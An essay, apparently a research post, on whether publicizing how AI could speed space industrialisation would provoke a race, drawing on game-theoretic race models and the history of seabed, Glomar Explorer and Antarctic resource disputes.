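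Officials have also argued that being early matters. In its 2019 report *The Future of Space 2060*, US Air Force Space Command concluded that space would become a major source of political, economic and military power for the nations that best organised themselves to exploit it. Within days of MacAskill's essay, Sean Duffy, then the acting head of NASA, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon, to be ready by 2030. He noted that China and Russia also planned one, and warned that the first country to succeed could declare a keep-out zone that hampered American plans. That December, President Trump ordered NASA to place the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030. Duffy's reasoning is close to a case for a pre-emptive claim, but it concerns a few good sites on the Moon and a reactor of about 100 kilowatts.

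Chinese scientists and officials have made similar arguments. Ye Peijian, a senior figure in China's lunar programme, compared the Moon and Mars to disputed islands in the seas around China. He said that if others got there first, they would take over, and later generations would blame those who could have gone but didn't. Bao Weimin of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the main state space contractor, suggested in 2019 that an economic zone between Earth and the Moon could produce $10 trillion a year by 2050. In January 2026, Chinese state media reported that the same contractor planned to build gigawatt-scale computing in space within five years. The report came at about the same time as SpaceX's application, so the Chinese plan is very unlikely to have been a response to it, although Musk had already been promoting orbital data centres for months. None of these statements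 is a funding commitment, and Ye was arguing for his own programme when he made the islands comparison.

Peter Garretson, a retired US Air Force officer, has spent years bringing statements like these to American attention. In *Scramble for the Skies* (2020), he and the political scientist Namrata Goswami argued that China sees space mainly as a source of long-term economic power, and that competition for its resources had already begun. Garretson also works with the American Foreign Policy Council, which ran the workshop exercise about a company claiming land on the Moon. He favours American expansion and has been making the case for moving early to defence officials in Washington, so a researcher who worries about a race would be joining that discussion late.

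Governments and companies have paid much less attention to the idea that AI could shorten the timetable. Bao was looking ahead to 2050 and Space Command to 2060, dates that suit a steady programme run by human engineers. The orbital computing plans have earlier dates, but in them AI is a reason to build satellites, and people on Earth still design and make them. Governments may have classified studies that go further.

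In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A 100-tonne seed would land there and turn lunar soil into a second factory within a year. NASA published the study in 1982, so the idea that space industry could double every year has been public for more than 40 years. NASA never funded the factory, partly because nobody had the automation it needed. Transformative AI would supply some of what was missing, and a new publication could bring that connection to officials' attention.

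### Whether MacAskill's judgment still holds

If MacAskill's remark applies to companies, evidence since August 2025 has weakened it. A company with rockets, an AI laboratory and tens of billions of dollars to spend has told investors that it wants to industrialise the Moon and move towards harnessing the Sun. Its controlling shareholder thinks a self-growing lunar city could exist in under ten years, so he plainly does not regard large expansion within 30 years as vanishingly unlikely.

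The remark still looks mostly right for governments. They discuss lunar bases, keep-out zones and orbital computing, increasingly as rivals, but their published plans don't allow for industry that doubles every year or faster. Still, it would be wrong to call them unaware, because an official who already believes that the first base on the Moon will get the best site would only have to accept that industry could grow that fast to foresee a much larger race.

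The potential gains from space expansion have had far more publicity than the rules for governing it. MacAskill's complaint was specifically that the parties did not seriously discuss proposals for governing expansion, and SpaceX's announcements do not show that they have begun. The FCC received an application that mentioned harnessing the full power of the Sun, and it gave the public about a month to comment on the application and on waivers of its licensing rules. That was within the FCC's remit, but no American agency is responsible for deciding how much of the Sun's output one company may use.

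### How much one advocate adds

A research paper could still matter even though Musk is already saying similar things to a much larger audience. SpaceX counts about 550 million monthly users across X, his social network, and Grok, his AI model, while a paper may have a few thousand readers. But perhaps a few hundred people could start a serious programme to industrialise space, and a paper that reached ten of them might have more influence than a post that reached ten million other people.

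A better measure is how much sooner a given decision-maker comes to believe something because of the publication. Suppose a ministry would have reached the belief on its own after *m* months, and the publication has a probability *q* of convincing it immediately. The publication then brings the belief forward by

expected advance = q × m

months on average. If the ministry believes it already, *m* is zero and the publication adds nothing. If it would have worked the idea out in two years and the publication has a 5% chance of convincing it, the expected advance is 1.2 months. If it would not have noticed for ten years, the same 5% gives six months. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what an advocate has to estimate, and it has to be done separately for each actor and each belief.

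Every major space power already knows that space resources are valuable, or would learn it almost immediately without publicity (*m* is close to zero). Washington and Beijing would also soon recognise the importance of being early, while countries without a large space programme would probably take longer. Most ministries may still be several years from understanding the AI timetable, although every new announcement from SpaceX or Google shortens that delay. A speech about how valuable space resources are therefore adds little. A briefing that explains to a defence ministry how AI could make a self-copying lunar factory practical within a decade might add much more, even if each fact in it is already public.

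A company that publicizes its plans can also raise or lower *q*. Many people have heard Musk's plans without believing them. Fortune reported in June 2026 that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030. An official can dismiss a lunar mass driver as salesmanship, particularly when the company selling it warns that it may not work. Independent researchers who consider the prospect dangerous would be harder to dismiss. They could convince people who have already heard the idea, an effect that an advocate would miss by counting only how many people have heard it. But Musk's association with the subject may lead some officials to ignore anyone who raises it.

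An advocate can check some of these guesses against documents. The FCC staff who explained Kardashev's scale got the idea from SpaceX's application and Kardashev's 1964 paper, both of which they cited. If official strategies later cite doubling times for space industry, or estimates of how long a lead would last, their footnotes may show whether those figures came from researchers. This evidence would come too late to inform the first publication, but an advocate could use it when planning the next.

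If governments already know so much that a warning can't provoke them, the warning can't do much to inform them either. An advocate who calls a warning harmless because governments already know the stakes therefore has to explain how it would still be useful. One good explanation is that SpaceX advertises the prize but has no reason to advertise limits on claiming it, so a publication about limits would give officials information they aren't already getting. That explanation fails if most of the publication describes how large the prize is and how soon someone could take it.

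## How a larger perceived prize changes behaviour

Someone who learns that space holds far more than they had supposed might hurry to claim it, or might conclude that there is plenty to share. Their response depends on how much they value the extra resources and how they expect others to react to the same news. An invented example with two actors shows both effects.

### Two actors and one prize

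Two governments can each try to grab the solar system or hold back. If both hold back, they later split a prize of size V equally. A government that grabs while the other holds back gets 0.8V but loses 30 by doing so. The units are arbitrary.

Suppose that value rises in proportion to resources, and that each government is sure the other will hold back. If the prize is V, holding is worth 0.5V and grabbing is worth 0.8V − 30, so grabbing is better once V exceeds 100. A government that values the prize at 60 expects 30 from holding and 18 from grabbing, so it holds. If it reads a report and comes to believe the prize is 200, it expects 100 from holding and 130 from grabbing, so it grabs, even though only its estimate has changed. People who worry about publicity usually have this danger in mind.

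But value might level off as resources grow. Let x units be worth u(x) = x/(x + 50), which climbs quickly at first and never reaches 1. Ignoring the cost, suppose a lone grab wins everything with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. At V = 100, grabbing is worth 0.8 × u(100) = 0.53 and holding is worth u(50) = 0.50, so grabbing is better. At V = 1,000, grabbing is worth 0.76 and holding 0.91. Holding is better whenever V is above 150. A government that can count on half of an enormous prize would risk losing that half for little extra value, so in this case news of a bigger prize makes it less inclined to grab.

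Real governments probably have some of each attitude. Extra resources eventually add little to food, health and comfort, but the desire for rank does not level off in the same way. A government that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival cares about its share, and an even split puts it no further ahead when the prize is a thousand times larger. For that government, a larger prize only makes the losses from trying to seize it seem trivial.

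So far neither side has had reason to fear the other. Now suppose that a government that holds while its rival grabs gets nothing, and that if both grab, the struggle leaves each with a value of 0.4. Let p be the chance that the rival grabs. At V = 1,000, holding is worth 0.91(1 − p) and grabbing is worth 0.76(1 − p) + 0.4p, so holding is better only if p is below about 27%.

| Prize V | Value of holding if the rival holds | Value of grabbing if the rival holds | Holding is best while p is below |
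|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.53 | never best |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 33% |

The last column never exceeds one third, however large the prize gets. Abundance lets a government tolerate some suspicion of its rival, but only up to that limit.

Suppose a government values the prize at 300, puts the chance of a rival's grab at 10%, and holds back. Then a widely read report persuades it that the prize is worth 1,000. That alone would make it more patient, but it knows that its rival has read the same report, so it raises its estimate of the chance of a rival's grab to 30%. It now grabs, although it is no greedier than before. Publicity therefore changes beliefs about rivals as well as beliefs about the prize, and an author who asks only whether readers will want the resources misses the effect on beliefs about rivals.

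Beliefs about rivals can also improve. At V = 1,000, both sides holding and both sides grabbing are each stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Lukas Finnveden made this point about threats and brinkmanship in his Forethought list of project ideas. He wrote that such situations often have many stable outcomes, that people's expectations of each other determine which one occurs, and that an early enough proposal for handling the situation might change those expectations.

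The shakiest assumption is that a side that holds back while its rival grabs gets nothing. Suppose it still got 5% of a prize of 1,000. Those 50 units are worth 0.5 to it, more than the 0.4 it would get by joining the grab, so it should hold back whatever its rival does. The same is true for any share above about 3.3%. In this example, exaggerating how completely the loser would be shut out does more to start a race than exaggerating the size of the prize.

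### Why actors might race at an expected loss

Most published models of this kind concern races to build AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. According to an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, the model rests on the assumptions that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be a catastrophe for everyone.

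Beyond a critical market size, firms in the model keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Staying out protects no one, as in the two-government example when the rival is sure to grab.

This model only partly fits space. If a company botches a factory on an asteroid, it loses the factory, and its rivals are no worse off. A shared catastrophe becomes possible if winning in space requires being first to transformative AI, or if rival claims lead to war. Anyone who uses this model to warn about a space race should say which of these they mean.

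Adding competitors also makes the model's race riskier, because each one shifts resources from safety to speed. A publication could therefore do harm by attracting new competitors, even if it had no effect on existing ones. But in the model, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the rush to develop AI comes from the prize. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. In the baseline, the labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a rule binding all of them. Removing the contest for the prize, while each lab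 still ignores the risk it imposes on the others, closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% with a lower assumed risk.

Those percentages somewhat overstate the prize's role. The contest accounts for less if Gan removes the ignored risk first, and averaging over both orders puts its share at 65% in the baseline and 44% at the lower risk. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would put half their computing into research. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and calculates what would explain it. The model can't show that real labs race for the prize, but if they do, a message that makes the prize look larger adds to the main cause of the hurry. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

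*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is worthwhile, arguing that racers may overestimate the upside and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The two-government example omits the second effect because it treats p as fixed, but a government that visibly prepares to grab gives its rival a reason to do the same.

### What racers know about each other

A much-simplified older model seems at first to support silence. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. They call this a special case of an information hazard.

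In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking less care. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

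Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | Half enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 73% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. When enmity is lower and μ is low, meaning that cutting corners matters more than skill, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself.

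None of this information concerns the prize, whose value every team knows from the start. The result is a reason to be careful with reports on how close each country is to self-replicating industry, but it has very little bearing on announcing that space is rich. In the model, a message about cosmic stakes most closely corresponds to a change in e. Persuading a team that a rival's victory would be permanent and total raises its e, which increases the danger at every level of information. With two teams, μ = 1 and neither knowing any team's capabilities, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

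The teams in this model also choose their safety level once, and they can't observe one another, respond or make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this matters, noting that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements.

### Hanson's wildfire

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presents the best-known model of a race for space itself. Colonies settle around stars, grow, and launch "seeds" towards unoccupied stars. Nobody enforces property rights in those stars, so each star goes to the first seed to arrive. The colonists are risk-neutral and share the same unchanging technology, and the process has been running for so long that only the fastest-spreading ways of life remain at the frontier. Nothing in the model corresponds to an announcement.

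In a stable version of this frontier, the enormous growth at each star goes into launching seeds. Most of them die on the way, and on average only one from each star founds a new colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

Selection drives the result, whatever the average colonist has heard or believes, because the colonists who care most about speed end up at the frontier and their descendants populate it. Selection will have little effect over the next few decades, when there will be only a handful of governments and companies and no generations of colonies to select among. A weak form of it may still operate, since the reader most eager to act on a publication will act first, however cautious the others are.

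If the first settlers behaved like the colonists in Hanson's model, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth at home had started to slow. Hanson left out risk aversion and technological change, which he thought a study of the start of colonization would need to include.

Others doubt the scale of the waste. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars with long-range settlement. Settling at long range uses limited resources and involves few generations, so competition has less opportunity to shape behaviour. Forethought finds it unclear how much a free-for-all would waste, partly because nobody knows how quickly a star's energy could be turned into faster or more numerous probes. In the worst case, a free-for-all could use up much of the possible value and favour settlers who want only to acquire more. To prevent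 this, Forethought proposes that every departing probe carry an AI that enforces rules against racing. Hanson's race depends entirely on the assumption that property is unprotected, which would no longer hold under those rules.

### Whether partial awareness is worst

If Finnveden was right that the world is in a middle ground, aware of AI's power but not yet frightened by it, telling people more could make them safer. A small change to the example produces such a middle ground, where a government with a partial idea of the prize behaves worse than one with no idea or an accurate one. Suppose that value levels off again, the rival is certain to hold, and grabbing reduces the value a government gets by 0.05. The government then holds at V = 10, because it would gain less than 0.05 by grabbing. It grabs at V = 30. At V = 100 it holds again, because half the prize is now worth more than a gamble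 on all of it.

Finnveden was thinking of danger, however, which affects the choice differently. If V is again 1,000 with no cost, but any grab, by one side or both, carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, holding is best as long as the rival is less than 48% likely to grab. Without the risk of disaster, that limit was 27%. With a 50% chance of disaster, it rises to 73%. But a government certain that its rival will grab still does better by joining in, because holding gets it nothing, while joining in is worth 0.32 if the risk of disaster is 20% and 0.2 if it is 50%.

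The formal models disagree in much the same way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI capabilities can run ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. Once the leader passes the threshold, both firms are exposed to disaster. The firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, racing no longer can. Both firms know the true risk in this model. A firm that saw the profits but missed the risk would presumably behave as if the risk were low, which is Finnveden's middle ground.

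*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state's choice depends on how bad it believes the catastrophe would be. The larger the winner's advantage, the worse the catastrophe must look before a pause is worthwhile, so a campaign that plays up both the prize and the danger could leave the states' choices unchanged. The model also gives a reason not to overclaim, because states are more inclined to race when they are confident about whether the technology is possible and who would get it first. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense.

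Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe hurts winner and loser equally, so the loss cancels out when each actor compares its options. Greater danger doesn't slow the race, and it enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational actors go ahead at an expected loss. Tan lists the weaponization of space among the other races that might work this way.

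Tan attributes the conflict with more hopeful models to timing. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, actors choose whether to start a race, and enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The example follows the same pattern, since the danger matters when p is moderate but not when it is close to 1. Nobody can yet build self-replicating industry in space, so there should still be time for fear of a shared disaster to encourage restraint. But companies are already racing to develop the AI needed to build it.

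There is some experimental evidence, though it comes from a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The planned comparison between the 60% and 90% groups found no significant difference in how often participants chose unsafe development. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which nearly doubled the odds.

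That is only modest evidence that beliefs about rivals matter more than warnings about danger. The finding about opponents came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed. Despite the paper's title, the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The risk fell on the individual player, so the experiment didn't test whether a shared catastrophe deters people. It also didn't vary the size of the prize.

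Officials may also accept a danger they understand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. UChicago Harris points out that some AI company leaders already warn publicly of the risks while pushing hard to develop the technology.

Finnveden's argument is therefore strongest early on, among actors who still partly trust each other, and for dangers that everyone shares. The usual argument about the stakes in space doesn't quite describe a shared danger. Its most vivid threat is that someone else will win everything, which would be terrible for the loser but attractive to the winner, so an official frightened by it has a reason to go faster. Anyone using the argument to support restraint would also have to explain how the race could ruin its winner,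 for example by starting a war or by forcing the use of AI that nobody had made safe.

### What silence does for the first to notice

Silence leads to restraint only if nobody notices the prize. Suppose one government notices it, while the other has never thought about it and so doesn't try to grab it. If value is proportional to the share obtained and the whole prize is worth 1,000, the first government expects 770 from grabbing and 500 from an equal split. It grabs, and the other loses everything without having had a chance to object.

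Even levelling-off value gives less protection against a grab when the rival isn't paying attention. The 0.8 chance of success assumed a rival that might resist, and an inattentive one is easier to beat. Once the chance of success passes about 0.95, grabbing is better than an equal split even at V = 1,000. An unaware government also can't negotiate a split.

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models give reasons against concealment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither can rely on the other to follow, and both may keep racing forever. When firms also doubt each other's rationality,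 they always race if trust is low, but might either stop at once or race to disaster if trust is intermediate.

At intermediate levels of trust, however, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping becomes self-sustaining again only when detection is fast enough.

Sharing the technology itself would go further than sharing news of it. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals. The equivalent for space would be publishing working designs for self-copying factories, which could help everyone or give a single fast builder what it lacked.

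The advantage of noticing the prize first depends on how long a lead lasts. RAND describes two possibilities for AGI. Rivals may invest and imitate until the early advantage is gone, or the leader may make its position permanent. A secret head start in space would be useful but not decisive in the first case, while in the second it could determine who gets the solar system. Believing that leads are permanent therefore makes both publicity and silence look most dangerous. Anyone who argues for silence because the first mover would win forever has to explain why the first mover would not be whoever noticed during the silence.

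There is still a case for silence if nobody has yet put the argument together, because it might delay everyone, including the first to notice, and give people time they could use to prepare. The case for silence has weakened since SpaceX described a lunar industry to its investors. Silence from researchers would now mainly affect governments that have not connected AI with the speed of growth in space.

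The risk of informing those governments depends on what they can do. In one pattern in Roussel and colleagues' model, the frontrunner pauses out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Telling a strong second-placed power about a brief opening in space could produce this pattern. A country with no heavy rockets and little AI can't join the race, but it can object and ask for a place in negotiations, so informing it is much less risky.

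## What happened when the wealth of the seabed, Antarctica and the Moon was publicized

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, governments argued over metals on the deep seabed, oil that might lie off Antarctica, and the resources of the Moon. In each case people publicized the resource, or a plan for sharing it, before anyone could extract it at a profit. The seabed is the closest parallel to publicizing the cosmic stakes of AI, because the diplomat who publicized the seabed's wealth used its size to argue for restraint.

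### Pardo's speech

In 1965 the American marine geologist John Mero published *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*, which described manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of ore lying across much of the Pacific floor. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, read Mero's estimates to a committee of the General Assembly. According to the official record, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he said the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use and enough cobalt for 200,000, while known reserves on land would last about 40 years for each. He added that a company could mine, ship and process the nodules for about $28.50 a ton and recover metal worth $40 to $100.

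He then warned that current law encouraged whoever had the technology to appropriate the ocean floor. He predicted a "competitive scramble" larger than the colonial division of Asia and Africa, and thought some countries might be tempted to seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" by controlling the seabed. He proposed making the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, closed to national claims and run by an international body for everyone's benefit, especially that of poor countries. Apart from this proposal, his argument is very close to the message about cosmic stakes, which also involves unsettled law and a winner nobody can dislodge.

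The figures were much too optimistic. Ranganathan, in *Ocean Floor Grab*, a history of seabed law, notes that Mero had cautioned that only a fraction of the wealth would be profitable to mine. Pardo left out the caution and called the estimates conservative. His copper figures also look wrong. He said 7.9 billion tons would last 6,000 years, which implies that the world used 1.3 million tons a year, about a third of what its mines produced in 1960. His dates were also wrong. He quoted an admiral's forecast that colonies of divers would be living and working nearly 500 metres down by 1975. He also expected commercial mining within a decade, but nobody mined the nodules commercially in that decade or the next four.

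### Whether the speech brought claims forward

The scramble Pardo described had begun before he spoke about it. In September 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the American continental shelf, the shallow ledge around the coast, simply by issuing a proclamation. Other governments copied him, and some Latin American countries claimed the seabed and the water above it out to 200 nautical miles. A 1958 convention then let each coastal state claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or further out if anyone could exploit it there, so the limit moved outward as technology improved. By the time Pardo spoke, the countries around the North Sea had divided its bed, and the United States had leased tracts under several hundred fathoms of water.

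Claims kept growing after the speech. Brazil extended its territorial sea to 200 miles in 1970, and the United States and Mexico both announced 200-mile zones in 1976. But the metals Mero described can't explain most of the new claims. These governments mainly wanted fish and oil, which are found near the coast, while the best-known nodule fields lie far out in the Pacific.

The campaign may still have encouraged some of them. In December 1969 the General Assembly declared, by 62 votes to 28 with 28 abstentions, that nobody should exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed. Countries had not yet agreed where national jurisdiction ended. The United States voted against the resolution, objecting that it gave governments a reason to claim more, since the moratorium would not apply to seabed a country had already claimed. Brazil issued its decree three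 months later, although it also had fisheries to protect and neighbours that had already claimed 200 miles.

The negotiations that followed the speech probably did more than the speech itself to extend national control. In 1970 President Nixon proposed to limit national jurisdiction to waters less than 200 metres deep and to share some of the revenue from the seabed beyond. American oil companies thought he was giving away a fortune. Developing countries also distrusted the plan, partly because it would have made coastal states "trustees" of a middle zone beyond that depth, a word that reminded them of colonial rule. The proposal failed, and the conference that opened in 1973 eventually gave every coastal state 200 miles of seabed, and more where the physical shelf extends further. Ranganathan reports that Tanzania and Sri Lanka changed their positions to support the 200-mile limit, and that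 India went against its own interest out of solidarity with other developing countries. Pardo had asked for a forum to prevent national claims, but it legalised many of them. He later estimated that at least 40% of the ocean came under some national claim.

Beyond the 200-mile line, countries showed more restraint. Within seven weeks of Pardo's speech, the Assembly set up a committee on the seabed, under a resolution that a Kenyan delegate recalled a year later in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1599th Meeting* (1968). On 17 December 1970, with no country voting against, the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that, as the study *Arvid Pardo* notes, reflected his proposal. Two months later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that kept nuclear weapons off the seabed, another danger Pardo had raised. In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, asked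 the State Department to protect its exclusive claim to 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, but the department declined to recognise the claim.

The idea of a new mining frontier did win over some people who wanted to move first. Carboex (2025), in *The United States, manganese nodules and the remaking of the deep seabed*, describes how Lee Metcalf, an American senator, promoted ocean mining in the 1970s as an alternative to mines on land. His 1971 bill to license American companies failed, but Congress passed a licensing law in 1980, and several other industrial countries soon passed similar laws. These laws are the closest to the pre-emptive claims that a critic of publicity would expect. But the American law disclaimed sovereignty, and it allowed no commercial mining before 1988, to leave time for a treaty.

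The publicity seems to have led to a common rule for the deep ocean and, less directly, to a more generous limit on national claims near the coast. It is hard to find a government that seized part of the deep seabed because of what Mero wrote or Pardo said.

### What the inflated figures did to the treaty

Delegates spent much of the next 15 years deciding how to share wealth that mostly did not exist. As land deposits turned up and estimates of the seabed's value fell, developing countries refused to accept the lower figures. Markus Schmidt, a historian of the talks whom Ranganathan quotes, recalls that when delegates urged caution, others defended the optimistic figures by saying they "were in print".

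Ranganathan found British records of talks among five industrial powers in 1973. Officials there acknowledged that a very few mining sites would be enough to meet even future demand, so the first companies to arrive would have an insurmountable advantage and there would be almost no money to share. They hesitated to tell the developing countries. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then the U.S. secretary of state, was still telling Kenyan officials that there were more than 100 valuable sites. The first-mover advantage was thus known mainly to the countries that could use it, and anyone who advocates silence about the cosmic stakes of AI has to worry about the same outcome.

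The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an international authority with its own mining arm, required companies to transfer technology, and capped production to protect mines on land. According to *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002), the United States, West Germany and Britain gave dissatisfaction with these rules as their main reason for rejecting the convention. In 1994, a new agreement removed the compulsory transfers and the subsidies for the mining arm. Germany and Britain then joined, but the United States has still not joined.

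Pardo's figures got the seabed onto the agenda within weeks, but then made it harder to write rules that the countries able to mine would accept. Ideology would have divided the delegates anyway, since many newly independent countries saw the seabed as a test of whether they could change the world economy, but a modest estimate of its wealth would have given them less to fight over.

Ranganathan also argues that Pardo's call for fair shares of the metal encouraged governments to think of the seabed mainly as a mining site, and that the treaty gave them little reason to ask whether anyone should mine it at all. Promoting a restraint agreement by describing how much energy and matter space contains could limit later debate in the same way.

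### The Glomar Explorer

While diplomats were negotiating, the CIA gave the world false evidence that someone had begun mining the seabed. A Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles had sunk in 1968 in about 16,500 feet of water north-west of Hawaii. The agency wanted to raise it without the Soviet navy noticing, and needed a cover story for the very large, unusual ship involved. According to a May 1974 memo to Kissinger, reported by Gizmodo, ocean mining was suitable because the industry was in its infancy and "potentially quite profitable".

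The billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to the project, and the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* sailed from California in June 1974. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) cites estimates that the operation cost as much as $500 million. To support its story, the agency sent executives to mining conferences to describe their plans. The marine-science blog Southern Fried Science reports that it also paid for research into whether seabed mining could make money and held workshops through intermediaries.

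This was close to an experiment on how people react when a rival seems to have started. In Shukman's *The secret on the ocean floor*, Dave Sharp, a CIA officer who had served on the ship, recalls that the story pushed up the share prices of companies in the field and led American universities to start courses in deep-sea mining. People reasoned that if Hughes was interested, they should be too. Officials and businesses in Hawaii complained that he would take all the minerals, although the site was 1,560 nautical miles away and they could not have mined it themselves. Share prices fell when reporters exposed the operation in early 1975.

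Mero's estimates had been in print for nine years when the ship sailed in 1974. The new information was that somebody rich had apparently spent a fortune on the strength of them. People who had ignored the prize paid attention when they thought a competitor was after it, much as the models of racing would predict. But the evidence is thin. Sharp helped carry out the deception and had some reason to remember it as a success, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the rise in share prices was due to the ship.

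It is also unclear how much real investment the story caused. HuffPost reports that real mining consortia formed and launched ships within three years. But Marine Technology News notes that companies were already beginning to explore for nodules when the CIA chose its cover, which would hardly have been believable otherwise. Work also continued after the story was exposed. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Deep-sea mining for manganese nodules*, a history project, dates the peak of efforts to test extraction to 1978 and 1979. Lockheed, one of the CIA's contractors, stayed interested in nodules even though it knew the mining story was false. A real company, Ocean Minerals, leased the ship the CIA had used, according to a passage by Elizabeth Kolbert of *The New Yorker* reproduced on the website Facts and Details. The deception probably brought some spending forward, but the companies that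 went on to test equipment at sea had their own reasons for doing so.

HuffPost also credits the ship with provoking poorer countries to demand an international seabed authority. That overstates the ship's role, because Pardo had already proposed one in 1967. The ship may well have convinced them that the matter was urgent, which would help explain why they held on to the old estimates for so long.

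Almost every seabed mining project stopped in the early 1980s. The Environment & Society Portal attributes this to low metal prices, technical problems and uncertainty about the law. The Maritime Executive, a shipping magazine, argues that no rational investor would risk $1.5 billion on a seabed mine without at least 20 years' rights to the site, recognised by more than a few friendly countries. The first company to reach a site therefore needed other governments' consent, which gave those governments some power over the company.

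### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already dealt with the most dangerous question, that of territorial claims. Seven of the twelve signatories claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty left existing claims as they were and barred new ones, but did not mention minerals.

In early 1973 a research ship, the *Glomar Challenger*, found traces of natural gas while drilling in the Ross Sea. The Arab oil embargo began that autumn. Press reports soon spread an estimate, attributed to the US Geological Survey, that 45 billion barrels of oil might lie under the Antarctic shelf, although no company had found a usable field. Unlike the seabed, Antarctica already had a forum, the two-yearly meetings of the treaty's voting members, who had begun to discuss minerals in 1972. In 1977 the members agreed to urge their citizens and other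 countries not to explore for minerals while the members worked out rules.

The reports also made more countries want to take part. Nine joined the treaty between 1961 and the end of 1979, and 18 joined in the 1980s, including China and India. A new member could vote only if it carried out substantial research, which in practice usually meant sending expeditions or building a station. India sent its first expedition in the southern summer of 1981–82 and had a vote by 1983. China opened a station in February 1985 and had a vote by October. Historians generally count the minerals talks among the main attractions, though prestige and science also drew countries in. The treaty's members also had a reason to welcome large developing countries, because from 1982 Malaysia was campaigning at the United Nations against control by a small club. The publicity was therefore followed by a rush to establish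 a presence in Antarctica, but the newcomers gained votes rather than territory.

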